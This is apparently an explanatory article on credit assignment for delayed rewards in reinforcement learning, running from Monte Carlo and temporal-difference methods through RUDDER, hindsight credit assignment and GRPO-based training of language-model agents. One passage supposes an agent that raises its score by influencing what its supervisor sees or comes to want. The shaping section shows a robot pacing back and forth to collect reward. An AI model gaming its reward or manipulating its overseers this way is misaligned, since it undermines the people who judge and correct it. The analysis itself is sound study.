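# Delayed and Retrospective Reward for Learning Agents: Credit Assignment over Long Horizons and the Re-scoring of Past Actions

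## Late outcomes and the problem of assigning credit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. The reward is high when things have gone well, but it doesn't show the agent which action was right. It often arrives late. A chess program gets the result only when the game ends, and a program that writes software may work for hours before anyone runs the tests. Barto, one of the founders of the field, points out that such feedback generally evaluates the consequences of everything the system has done so far. Learning from it therefore requires working out how much each earlier action contributed to the later outcome, good or bad. This problem is called credit assignment.

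Suppose a delivery robot leaves a depot on a route of 100 steps. In the first step it takes either a red key or a blue key. It then drives through corridors, gaining or losing small amounts of reward for reasons unrelated to the key, such as a blocked passage. In the last step it tries a locked door. The blue key opens the door and earns a reward of 1, while the red key earns nothing. Only the choice of key matters, and its effect appears 99 steps later, after many chance gains and losses.

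Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate credit with a problem that has the same structure, where the first move alone decides the outcome. They attribute the difficulty to feedback that is late, noisy and uninformative about its causes, which makes it hard to tell a lucky result from an earned one.

### The basic terms

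A state is the situation in which the agent finds itself: for the robot, its position and the key it carries. An action is what it does there. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses actions. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the full record of it (situations, actions and rewards in order) is a trajectory. The return is the sum of rewards over a trajectory, with later rewards usually discounted:

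G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 all rewards count equally.

The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's expected return from that state onwards if it follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better that action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

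Suppose the robot takes each key half the time, the luck in the corridors averages out to zero, and there is no discounting. The depot then has a value of 0.5. Taking the blue key has an action value of 1 and an advantage of +0.5, and taking the red key has an advantage of −0.5. A turn in the corridor that doesn't affect later rewards has an advantage of zero. An agent that knew these numbers would have solved its credit assignment problem. Pignatelli and colleagues treat action values as a proxy for an action's influence on the outcome, and add that credit still has no settled mathematical definition. In practice, the agent has to estimate values or advantages from a limited number of trajectories, and methods differ in how they do this.

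A sensor on the door can supply the robot's reward. For a chatbot, the reward often comes from people, who cannot read and score every answer during training. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict the score a human or other judge would give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model on human ratings or comparisons, usually through a reward model. Zhang (2026) writes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that this method became established with InstructGPT, a 2022 system from OpenAI. InstructGPT's answers ran to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reward model gave one score to the whole answer. Language models that act as agents now produce far longer trajectories, with 10 to 100 or more turns of acting and observing. Trajectories in one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites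 averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In such tasks, the reward typically comes only at the end.

### Monte Carlo learning

The credit assignment problem predates most of the methods for solving it. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked how a machine that wins a game can "assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions" that led to it.

The simplest way to assign credit is to give every decision credit for the whole result. In Monte Carlo learning, the agent plays an episode to the end, adds up the rewards, and moves its value estimate for each action it took closer to that total, called the return. It can leave out rewards that came before an action, since the action cannot have caused them. Given enough episodes, the average return after an action approaches the action's true value, however long the delay, and the agent needs no model of how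 the action led to the reward.

The full return is a noisy measure of a single choice. Suppose each of the robot's 100 steps adds independent random reward with a variance of 1. The return then has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, while the choice of key changes it by only 1. If the robot tries each key in n episodes and compares the two average returns, the standard error of the difference is √(100/n + 100/n), or √(200/n). For the true effect of 1 to equal two standard errors, n must be 800. The robot therefore needs 1,600 episodes in all, and even then the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. If the robot had known that its choice of key affected only the reward at the door, it could have compared that reward alone, and 8 episodes per key would have met the same standard. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the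 number of steps whose random rewards are included in the return.

Minsky described an early failure of this kind. Friedberg's program generated random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer and ran them. When one succeeded, its individual instructions became more likely in later trials. The method learned to solve some trivial problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. This was partly because it changed one instruction at a time, which made the search steps too small. Minsky mostly blamed the way it assigned credit. A working program succeeds because groups of instructions function together, so rewarding instructions individually misses what made the program work. Dividing the credit equally, with a millionth for each of a million decisions, would be sound only if the decisions were largely independent.

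Whole-episode credit is crude but still widely used. Zhang notes that several common algorithms for language models, including GRPO, give every token in an answer the same advantage, which works tolerably well for short answers. In a long agent trajectory, one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct actions after it all receive the same penalty.

### Temporal-difference learning

The second classic method allows learning before the final outcome is known. Its best-known early use was in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of a position by comparing it with the evaluation of a later one, so it could learn at each move. Richard Sutton took up the general problem in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*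 (1988), he isolated the method from the larger systems that had contained it and proved the first formal results about it.

Sutton's introductory example is a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecast is 50%, on Tuesday 75%. A conventional learner waits for Saturday and then corrects every forecast of the week against what happened. A temporal-difference learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's figure is in. In reinforcement learning the rule for a single step is:

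V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here s′ is the next state, and the expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of s′, minus the value the agent had expected. The learning rate α is the fraction of this error that each update corrects.

An estimate can be a better training target than the actual result, as Sutton illustrates with a board game. Suppose long experience has shown that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position, goes from there into the bad one, and happens to win. Monte Carlo learning associates the new position with winning, while temporal-difference learning associates it with the bad position. The latter conclusion is sounder because the luck that came afterwards has no bearing on how good the new position is. Similarly, if the robot had accurate values for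 "in the corridor with the blue key" and "in the corridor with the red key", it could judge its first choice without the noise of the other 99 steps.

One-step updates, however, are slow to learn those values. In a simplified version of the route with ten steps, no noise and no discounting, all values start at zero and the robot updates each state in the order it visits them. In the first episode, the first nine updates change nothing because the next state's value is also zero, and only the last state, next to the reward, gains value. In the second episode the ninth state gains some too, and each further episode extends the gain back by one state. The reward therefore takes ten episodes to affect the first state, whose value is then only about 0.001 with a learning rate of one half. Monte Carlo learning would have set all ten values to 0.5 after a single episode. Sutton pointed out that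 updating a sequence from its end to its beginning removes this delay, but this requires storing the sequence and waiting for it to finish.

Temporal-difference learning has another weakness that matters for long delays. It passes credit through states, so the states have to contain whatever links the cause to the effect. If the robot's sensors do not register which key it is carrying, the corridor looks the same after either choice and has one value, halfway between success and failure. One-step updates then give the first choice no credit, however many episodes the robot plays. Sutton gave an equivalent case for the board game, in which the bad position usually leads to a loss but always leads to a win when reached from the new position. Monte Carlo learning handles both cases because it ties the first action directly to the final result.

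Minsky had already identified a different danger in using learned signals as rewards. He considered a machine that detects which events tend to accompany reward and then treats those events as rewarding in themselves, so that each can make further events rewarding. Such a machine could handle chains of subproblems and eventually work without its trainer, but he warned that "the values of the system may drift to a non-adaptive condition."

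### Eligibility traces

Sutton's paper also combined the two methods into one family. The error of a forecast equals the sum of the later changes in the forecast. If a forecast of rain goes from 50% to 75% and then it rains, the original error of 50 points is the sum of two changes of 25 points. A learner can therefore apply each change to all the earlier predictions as it occurs, and in the simplest setting the total correction equals that of the conventional method. It can also apply each change more weakly to older predictions. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the effect fades.

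The eligibility trace does this by keeping a fading mark on each state the agent has visited. On every step, the agent multiplies all the marks by γλ, then adds 1 to the current state's mark. It then updates the value of each marked state in proportion to the current temporal-difference error multiplied by that state's mark. With λ = 0, the agent updates only the current state, which is the one-step method. With λ = 1 and updates held back to the end of the episode, this becomes Monte Carlo learning. On the ten-step route, with λ = 0.9 and γ = 1, the first state's mark is 0.9⁹, about 0.39, when the reward arrives, so the agent begins to learn about its first choice in the first episode. On the full route of 100 steps, the mark would be 0.9⁹⁹, about 0.00003, so the reward would barely change the first state's value.

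Sutton tested the family on a random walk along seven states in a row. Each walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end, and the learner must estimate the chance of finishing on the right from each of the five inner states. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learner went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its estimates settled, λ = 0 gave the smallest error and λ = 1 the largest. The Monte Carlo estimates (λ = 1) fitted the ten walks best, including their chance variation, and so predicted new walks worse. When the learner saw each set only once, the best λ was about 0.3, because λ = 0 passed information back too slowly. On a 19-state walk, the test case in the lecture slides *Eligibility Traces*, intermediate values again did best. Both tests favour small λ in that the learner can always see which state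 it is in, unlike a robot that cannot tell its keys apart.

### Discounting and the horizon

The discount factor γ changes the return itself, and so what counts as success, while the parameter λ affects how the agent estimates the return. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so it would have to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate reward to count equally.

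Designers discount future rewards to keep the sum finite in tasks that never end and to reduce noise from the distant future. But discounting makes the robot's problem harder. Discounted back to the depot, the reward at the door shrinks to 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, while the noise from the early steps stays almost at full strength. The robot then needs about 2,500 episodes per key instead of 800. And if the red key came with an immediate reward of 0.5, taking it and leaving the door shut would give a higher discounted return than opening the door.

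Discounting thus sets a soft limit on the horizon, the number of steps ahead that a reward can be and still influence the training of an action. With γ = 0.99, this limit is roughly 100 steps. A designer can also cut the horizon off at a fixed number of steps or, at the extreme, train each action only on the reward that immediately follows it.

### Learning from old records

On-policy learning uses data that the current policy produced. Off-policy learning uses data from an older or different policy, often from a replay buffer, which stores past experience for the agent to keep learning from. One-step updates suit stored data well. If a robot's turn in a corridor led to a certain room, that record stays true however the policy changes. A whole return goes out of date sooner, because it also reflects all the later choices of the policy that controlled the robot at the time, and the current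 policy might choose differently.

A stored reward stays valid only as long as the goal and the judge behind it do, and a designer can replace it. Relabelling means replacing the goal or reward attached to stored experience before learning from it. Re-scoring means judging a past action by a reward function or goal that was not in force when the agent acted.

### Four things that hindsight can change

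Suppose the robot has finished its route and the full record is available. Hindsight can alter the lesson of that record in four ways.

1. **How a fixed reward is divided among the actions.** The door opened and earned 1. A learning method can move that 1 from the last step to the first, where the robot took the blue key. Reward redistribution, the idea behind the RUDDER algorithm, does this, and methods based on hindsight probabilities pursue the same end by asking how likely an action was, given the outcome that followed.
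2. **The goal against which the action is scored.** The robot took the red key and ended up in front of a closed door. As an attempt to open the door, the trip failed. As an attempt to reach that spot in the corridor it succeeded, and the agent can learn from it as such.
3. **What the judge knows.** A supervisor who rates the choice of key at the depot has to go by how promising it looks, which is foresight approval. A supervisor who rates it after the robot has tried the door gives hindsight feedback, a judgement made once the real or simulated consequences are known. The supervisor wants the same thing on both occasions.
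4. **The judge's own standard.** A month later the supervisor has decided that the door ought to stay locked, or the developers have trained a new reward model on newer ratings. The record and the known facts are unchanged, and the score is different.

Without discounting, dividing a fixed reward differently among the steps of a trajectory does not change its total, so the best trajectories remain the best. The other three changes can alter the score, and they also raise the question of whether the agent can influence them. A robot could earn a high score without doing the original task any better if it could affect which goal its supervisor later writes into the record, what the supervisor sees, or what the supervisor comes to want.

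In practice the last two are hard to separate. A supervisor who approved of the red key in the morning and disapproves of it in the evening may have learned that the door stayed shut, or may have come to care about a different door. The two ratings alone don't show which happened, so we would also need a record of what the supervisor knew and wanted at each point.

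## RUDDER: moving a late reward to the step that earned it

A learning method can move a late reward to an earlier step without changing the goal, the judge or the total reward. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards", did this with a network that predicts the final return at every step of an episode. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward.

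### How the method works

RUDDER repeats five operations as the agent trains:

1. The agent plays episodes, and a buffer keeps those whose returns surprised the network most.
2. The network trains on the buffer. It predicts the return at every step, and its error at the last step counts most.
3. The program subtracts each prediction from the one that follows. The difference becomes the reward for that step.
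4. If the last prediction misses the true return, the program pays out the remainder as a correction, either in one piece at the end or in equal parts to all steps.
5. The agent learns from the new rewards with a standard algorithm.

Suppose a task has four steps and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that the predicted return is the probability of success. In one successful episode, the predictions after the four steps are 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The first step receives the initial 0.5, and the others receive 0, 0.3 and 0.2. The rewards still sum to 1. The second step receives 0 because it did not change the predicted probability of success.

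Now suppose the last step ruins the attempt, and the final prediction is 0. The rewards are 0.5, 0, 0.3 and −0.8, which sum to 0. The third step still receives 0.3 even though the episode failed, whereas Monte Carlo learning would have credited it with the episode's return of 0.

For the delivery robot, a good predictor raises its forecast as soon as the robot takes the blue key, so the robot gets the reward for opening the door 99 steps early. Gains and losses in the corridors change the forecast only when they happen, so they no longer obscure the effect of the choice of key.

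However, if the robot's state always shows which key it carries, the network can predict the return from the last state alone, and the step that mattered, at the depot, would receive no reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They avoid it by feeding the network the differences between successive states. The key appears in these differences only when the robot picks it up, so the network has to store that event, and its prediction changes at that step.

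### Why the best policy stays the same

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They therefore have the same best policy. Redistribution meets a stricter condition, since it preserves the return of every trajectory.

The argument holds only without discounting. With γ = 0.99, moving the robot's reward 99 steps earlier would make it count about 2.7 times as much. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore set γ = 1 and assume that episodes end.

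Many redistributions preserve the return, including useless ones that leave all the reward at the end. The authors call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero. They prove that this holds exactly when the expected reward for each step is the change in action value:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

A perfect forecast already accounts for everything foreseeable, so its later changes average zero. The agent can then judge an action by averaging the reward that immediately follows it. This average differs from the original action value by the same amount for every action in a state, so the advantages are unchanged.

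This redistribution has two drawbacks. Each step's reward now also depends on the previous step, which breaks an assumption behind standard temporal-difference learning. The redistribution is also optimal only for the policy whose action values it uses, so the network has to keep learning as the policy improves.

RUDDER gives the example of a dealer who repairs and sells pocket watches and wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The dealer knows the sale price but learns the delivery cost only later. Suppose a watch sells for 100, the repair costs 60, packing costs 10, and shipping costs 10 in fair weather or 30 in snow, with equal probability. The profit is then 20 or 0. If the dealer knows that delivery, including packing, costs 30 on average, adding 30 to the repair bill makes the expected future cost zero, and the dealer can tell from the average bill whether the repair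 is profitable.

The dealer doesn't know the packing cost of a new brand, and the weather obscures it. A network trained on past deliveries can learn how much snow adds to the cost and attribute the extra 20 to it. The remaining packing cost is steady, so the dealer can measure it from a few sales. RUDDER's advantage over Monte Carlo learning depends on finding such patterns. If nothing in the record explains the noise, the predictor has to average it out, as Monte Carlo learning does.

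### Potential-based shaping

RUDDER had a forerunner in reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner. This can go wrong. A robot that earns 0.1 for every step towards the door and loses nothing for steps away from it can collect more by pacing back and forth than by making its delivery. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards of the wrong form, and identified a safe one. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward for a move from s to s′:

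F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, a step back now costs exactly what the step forward earned. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards telescopes: every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot change where it started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of added reward may change the best policy.

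Shaping is a special case of redistribution when there is no discounting and the potential is zero at the start and end. If the potential in between is the predicted return, the rewards are the same as RUDDER's. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) assigns credit this way to train conversational agents. Each turn receives the rise in potential it causes, and the last turn receives the final score minus the credit already assigned.

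Designers, however, often base the potential on something simple, such as the distance to a goal. Most of the late reward then stays at the end, and a temporal-difference learner still has to pass it back to earlier steps. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as starting the learner with different action values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the learner has to correct where it is wrong.

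### Results on artificial tasks and Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed each of their three main artificial tasks to expose a weakness of a rival method. The Choice, a variant of the watch problem, is meant to be hard for Monte Carlo learning. The first action determines the average reward, but the reward arrives only at the end, after chance events have added noise to it. The table gives the mean number of episodes, over 100 runs, that each method needed to learn the right first action. Q-learning is a temporal-difference method for learning action values.

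| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with eligibility traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay. The RUDDER paper describes the speed-up as exponential, but these figures show slower than exponential growth. When the delay is 3.5 times as long, Monte Carlo learning needs 4.6 times as many episodes and Q-learning needs 5.8 times as many.

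The Trace-Back task is designed to be hard for reward shaping. The agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and +150 at the end, while any other pair gives +50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER needed between 1,000 and 1,200 episodes on average. Standard potential-based shaping needed at least 170,000, and the best variant, whose potentials also depended on actions, needed about 36,000. The RUDDER paper leaves Monte Carlo learning out of this comparison because it does not pass reward information back from step to step, although the paper notes that Monte Carlo solves the task very fast. The third task is designed to be hard for temporal-difference learning. The agent must defuse a bomb instead of running away, and RUDDER was again the fastest method.

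The Atari test was broader. The authors trained agents on 52 games with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training a policy network, with and without RUDDER. They singled out four games with long delays, and final scores rose in all of them:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

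In Bowling, the game gives a reward only after a turn ends, which can take more than 200 frames. RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball. In Seaquest, it rewarded the submarine for surfacing to refill its oxygen. The gain was much less clear across all 52 games, where RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 and plain PPO in 23. In Gopher, PPO scored 102,916 and RUDDER scored 23,367. According to the paper, RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed, because training its network takes extra time.

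### When the predictor pays for luck

RUDDER pays a step for a change in the prediction, whatever caused it. Suppose the robot turns a corner and finds the passage clear, and the predicted return rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The step earns 0.3, although the robot did nothing to clear the passage. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) illustrates the distinction with two people who buy lottery tickets. Only one wins, but both made equally good choices. The paper splits a return into a part that the agent's actions caused and a part that came from chance. In a task whose only reward comes at the end, an optimal RUDDER payment splits in the same way:

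Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)]

The first bracket is the advantage of the action. The second is luck, or how much better the new state was than expected. With a perfect predictor, the luck does little harm because every action available to the robot at the corner gets the same bonus of 0.3, which cancels when the agent compares actions.

An imperfect predictor can make errors that do not cancel. Suppose the robot happened to pass a certain window in many of its successful trips, and the predictor has learned to raise its prediction by 0.2 there. The robot then earns 0.2 for passing the window, and the correction at the end of the episode subtracts the same 0.2.

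With that correction, the rewards still sum to the true return however bad the predictor is, so the best policy does not change. This is the only guarantee that holds for every predictor. The agent's behaviour affects how the return is divided among the steps, because the network learns from the agent's own episodes. But the agent cannot raise its total by seeking out whatever the network overrates.

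The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and a learner may still fail to find it. Much of RUDDER's speed comes from learners that use only the immediate reward, and such a learner counts the 0.2 at the window but not the later correction. A learner that counts every reward up to the end avoids this mistake but faces the long delay again. Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent also estimates the reward still to come and adjusts for it. In the Atari tests, they mixed the original and redistributed rewards, and gave the redistributed ones no weight when the network's last prediction was off by 20% or more of the largest return so far.

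These precautions were not always enough. In Hero, where the authors observed spurious redistributed rewards, the final score fell from 32,383 to 15,068. In Qbert, the network overfitted to the first levels, and the score fell from 28,763 to 16,631.

### What later work changed

Many later methods kept the idea but replaced the predictor. An LSTM needs many episodes, including some successful ones, which are rare in hard tasks. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from a few successful demonstrations. It compares them using sequence alignment, a technique biologists use to compare genes, and redistributes the reward according to the pattern they share. Its agent mined a diamond in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of subtasks, "though not frequently".

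Other researchers dropped the step-by-step forecast. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that spreads the return evenly over all steps and another that learns a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return.

RUDDER dates from the period of LSTMs and Atari games, but researchers still use the idea in 2026. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) keeps the LSTM and applies it to rewards formulated with the help of a language model. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Hochreiter, who co-wrote the RUDDER paper, also worked on this version. It needs no separate predictor. It splits the reasoning into segments and, after each one, measures the probabilities that the language model itself assigns to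 the reference answer and a reference solution. The changes in these probabilities determine each segment's share of the reward.

In tests on a model with 4 billion parameters, the method scored higher than GRPO, which gives every token the same credit, on four of five mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, a competition exam, it scored 90.8% against GRPO's 85.0%, but on AIME 2025 it scored slightly lower, 58.3% against 60.0%. Each of these exams has only 30 questions, so the larger gap amounts to fewer than two questions. The method also used 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as GRPO.

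It measures progress towards one known solution, so if a problem has several very different solutions, a segment that leads to one of the others may get little credit or even a meaningless score.

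## Hindsight credit assignment, from small test problems to language-model agents

RUDDER predicts the return at each step and rewards changes in that prediction. Hindsight credit assignment starts from an outcome that has already happened and estimates which action is likely to have led to it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) showed that an agent can calculate ordinary action values this way. As with RUDDER, the goal and the way outcomes are judged stay the same.

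### The ratio of two probabilities

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B with equal probability. A leads to success 90% of the time and B 30% of the time. Success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives 0. In 100 attempts, the agent takes each action 50 times on average, succeeding 45 times with A and 15 times with B, so the overall probability of success is 0.6. Of the 60 successes, 45 began with A, so the hindsight probability of A, which is the probability that an attempt began with A given that it succeeded, is 0.75. For B it is 0.25.

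Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and h(a | s, y) the probability that the agent took a, given that it later reached outcome y. The method weights the outcome by the ratio h/π. For A this is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and for B it is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the ratio a second meaning:

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

The right-hand side is the probability of the outcome after this action divided by its probability under the policy as a whole. A makes success 1.5 times as likely, and B makes it half as likely. Multiplying the overall success rate by each ratio recovers the action values, 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 for A and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for B.

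With rewards at many steps, each reward gets its own ratio:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σ γᵏ · h(a | s, sₖ)/π(a | s) · rₖ ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, sₖ is the state k steps later, rₖ is the reward received there, and the sum runs over all later steps. The expectation is taken over attempts that begin with any action the policy might choose, so the agent can use one attempt to update every action. A success that began with A counts towards A with a weight of 1.5 and towards B with a weight of 0.5, whereas Monte Carlo learning would have updated only A.

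A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to whether the agent reached that state. The advantage formula weights each later reward by h/π − 1, so rewards that the action did not affect have a weight of 0. For the delivery robot's choice of key, these would include the chance gains and losses in the corridors, provided their ratios were 1.

In practice the agent has to learn the hindsight probabilities. It trains a network to predict, from a state and a later state, which action it took in the earlier one. This is an ordinary classification problem, because the agent has a record of the actions it took. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that it is often easier than learning to simulate the environment, because there are usually far fewer actions than states.

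They also derived a version that uses the return G in place of a later state. It gives each attempt that began with the action a credit of (1 − π/h)·G, then averages these credits. In the example, a success after A earns 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third, while a success after B earns 1 − 0.5/0.25 = −1. B gets negative credit even when it succeeds, because successes usually come from A. The averages are 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 for A and 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 for B, which are the correct advantages.

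### Three small test problems

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with a standard policy-gradient method on three very small tasks, averaging 100 runs of each.

In Shortcut, the agent moves along a chain of states towards a final reward and receives a penalty of 1 for every step. In each state it can continue along the chain or jump straight to the end. An agent that usually continues rarely sees what the jump does, so ordinary sampling estimates the jump's advantage poorly. Hindsight helps because every arrival at the end, by any route, provides evidence about the jump. The state-based version switched to the shortcut faster than the standard method, and its estimates stayed more accurate when the jump was rare.

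The Delayed Effect task resembles the robot's route. The first choice determines whether the final state brings a reward or a penalty, and the states in between look the same to the agent. A learner that relied on value estimates for those middle states failed, for the same reason as a robot that cannot sense its key. A learner that used Monte Carlo returns solved the task, but its performance fell as the experimenters added random rewards along the way. The state version performed best under this noise. The return version did no better than the standard method, because the return contains the noise.

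The third task, Ambiguous Bandit, has no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other's, and the rewards in the two states overlap. Both hindsight versions learned faster than the standard method. When the experimenters hid which state the agent had reached, only the return version still learned faster than the standard method.

These results show that the idea works where a network can easily learn the hindsight probabilities. Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems to later work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) listed the remaining obstacles, including the difficulty of learning these probabilities from limited data.

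### COCOA: credit for traces

Conditioning on states has a more basic problem. Suppose the robot's state shows which key it is carrying. If it is in the corridor with the blue key, it must have taken the blue key at the depot. The hindsight probability of that choice is therefore 1, and since the robot takes each key half the time, the ratio is 2. For the red key, the ratio is 0. The choice of key had nothing to do with the passage being blocked, but because it left a trace in the state, every chance reward in the corridor now counts for one key and against the other. This brings back the noise. Delayed Effect avoided this problem because its middle states did not show the first choice.

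Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) proved in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, with no randomness, the state version becomes equivalent to REINFORCE, the basic Monte Carlo method for training a policy, and loses its advantage. Milder forms of the problem are common because camera images and continuous measurements almost always contain some trace of earlier actions, and a policy often needs that detail to act well.

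Their remedy, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), replaces the later state with the reward itself or with a learned description of the object that produced it. It measures whether the agent would still have obtained the reward after a different action. For a rewarding outcome u, the contribution of action a is:

w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1

For the robot, the reward at the door gives the blue key a contribution of +1 and the red key −1. A loss of 0.5 in a blocked passage is equally likely with either key, so it gives both a contribution of 0, whatever the robot's state shows.

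Meulemans and colleagues proved that the resulting updates are correct on average if u contains everything needed to predict the reward and the hindsight probabilities are exact. In a simplified setting with one decision and one late reward, they also proved that conditioning on the reward alone gives the least noisy updates. Adding information about the state makes them noisier, up to the level of REINFORCE. They saw the same pattern in an artificial tree of states where they could control how much each state revealed about earlier actions.

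The main test was a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. As the corridor got longer, the state version and the standard methods got worse, while COCOA continued to perform well. The tasks were small enough to calculate the correct updates exactly, which showed that the improvement came from updates with less noise and less systematic error. However, conditioning on the reward alone cannot distinguish the door from a parcel in the corridor that also gives a reward of 1, so the learned description of the object becomes crucial in that case.

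One weakness of COCOA is that it applies hindsight only to later rewards and credits an action with the full reward received at the same step. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a 50-step task where only the first choice, whether to take an umbrella, matters. Each step before the last gives a reward of −0.08 or +0.12 at random, and the last gives 0.02 for the right choice and −0.02 for the wrong one. COCOA learned slowly even when given the true hindsight probabilities. Extending the ratio to immediate rewards made learning much faster. In a separate one-step problem, the same change cut the variance of the updates from 5.99 to 0.11.

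Ramesh and colleagues also found limits to the whole approach. Standard methods with a learned value function remain preferable when informative feedback follows soon after an action. The hindsight probabilities also depend on the policy and change as the agent improves, so the network that predicts them usually has to learn from fresh data rather than a replay buffer.

### GRPO: one score for a whole trajectory

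Interest in hindsight credit grew again when developers began to train language models as agents. They often use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which doesn't need a separate network to estimate values. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i receives an advantage based on how its reward Rᵢ compares with the group's:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed and receive 1 while the rest receive 0, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it.

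That is a coarse signal for a long trajectory. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a reward only for success, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. Researchers cited in the survey found that agents trained this way could start repeating themselves, because the signal was too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the group mean measures the chance of success at the start of the task, but that chance changes along the way. Suppose it is 25% at the start and 90% by turn 10, after the agent has found the right product in an online shop. If the agent then succeeds, that is weak evidence that the action at turn 11 was good, yet that action receives the same +1.73 as the one that found the product.

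### HCAPO: the model re-scores its own actions

Applying the 2019 method directly to a language model is difficult. An action may be a whole sentence, so the agent cannot list all the alternatives, and training a separate network to predict them would be expensive. In March 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed using the language model itself. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. The model attempts the task several times, and the environment reports which attempts succeeded.
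2. For each step, the program adds the final outcome to the prompt. The model does not write anything new. The program reads off the probability that the model, with this added knowledge, assigns to the action it actually took.
3. The program averages these probabilities over the tokens of the action, so that long actions do not score lower merely because they are long.
4. It divides each action's score by the mean score of all actions in the same attempt, and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
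5. It multiplies this weight by the discounted reward, standardises the product and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

A safeguard removes negative hindsight corrections from successful attempts. Scoring needs little compute because the model only reads existing text, and it accounted for 8.3% of the training time.

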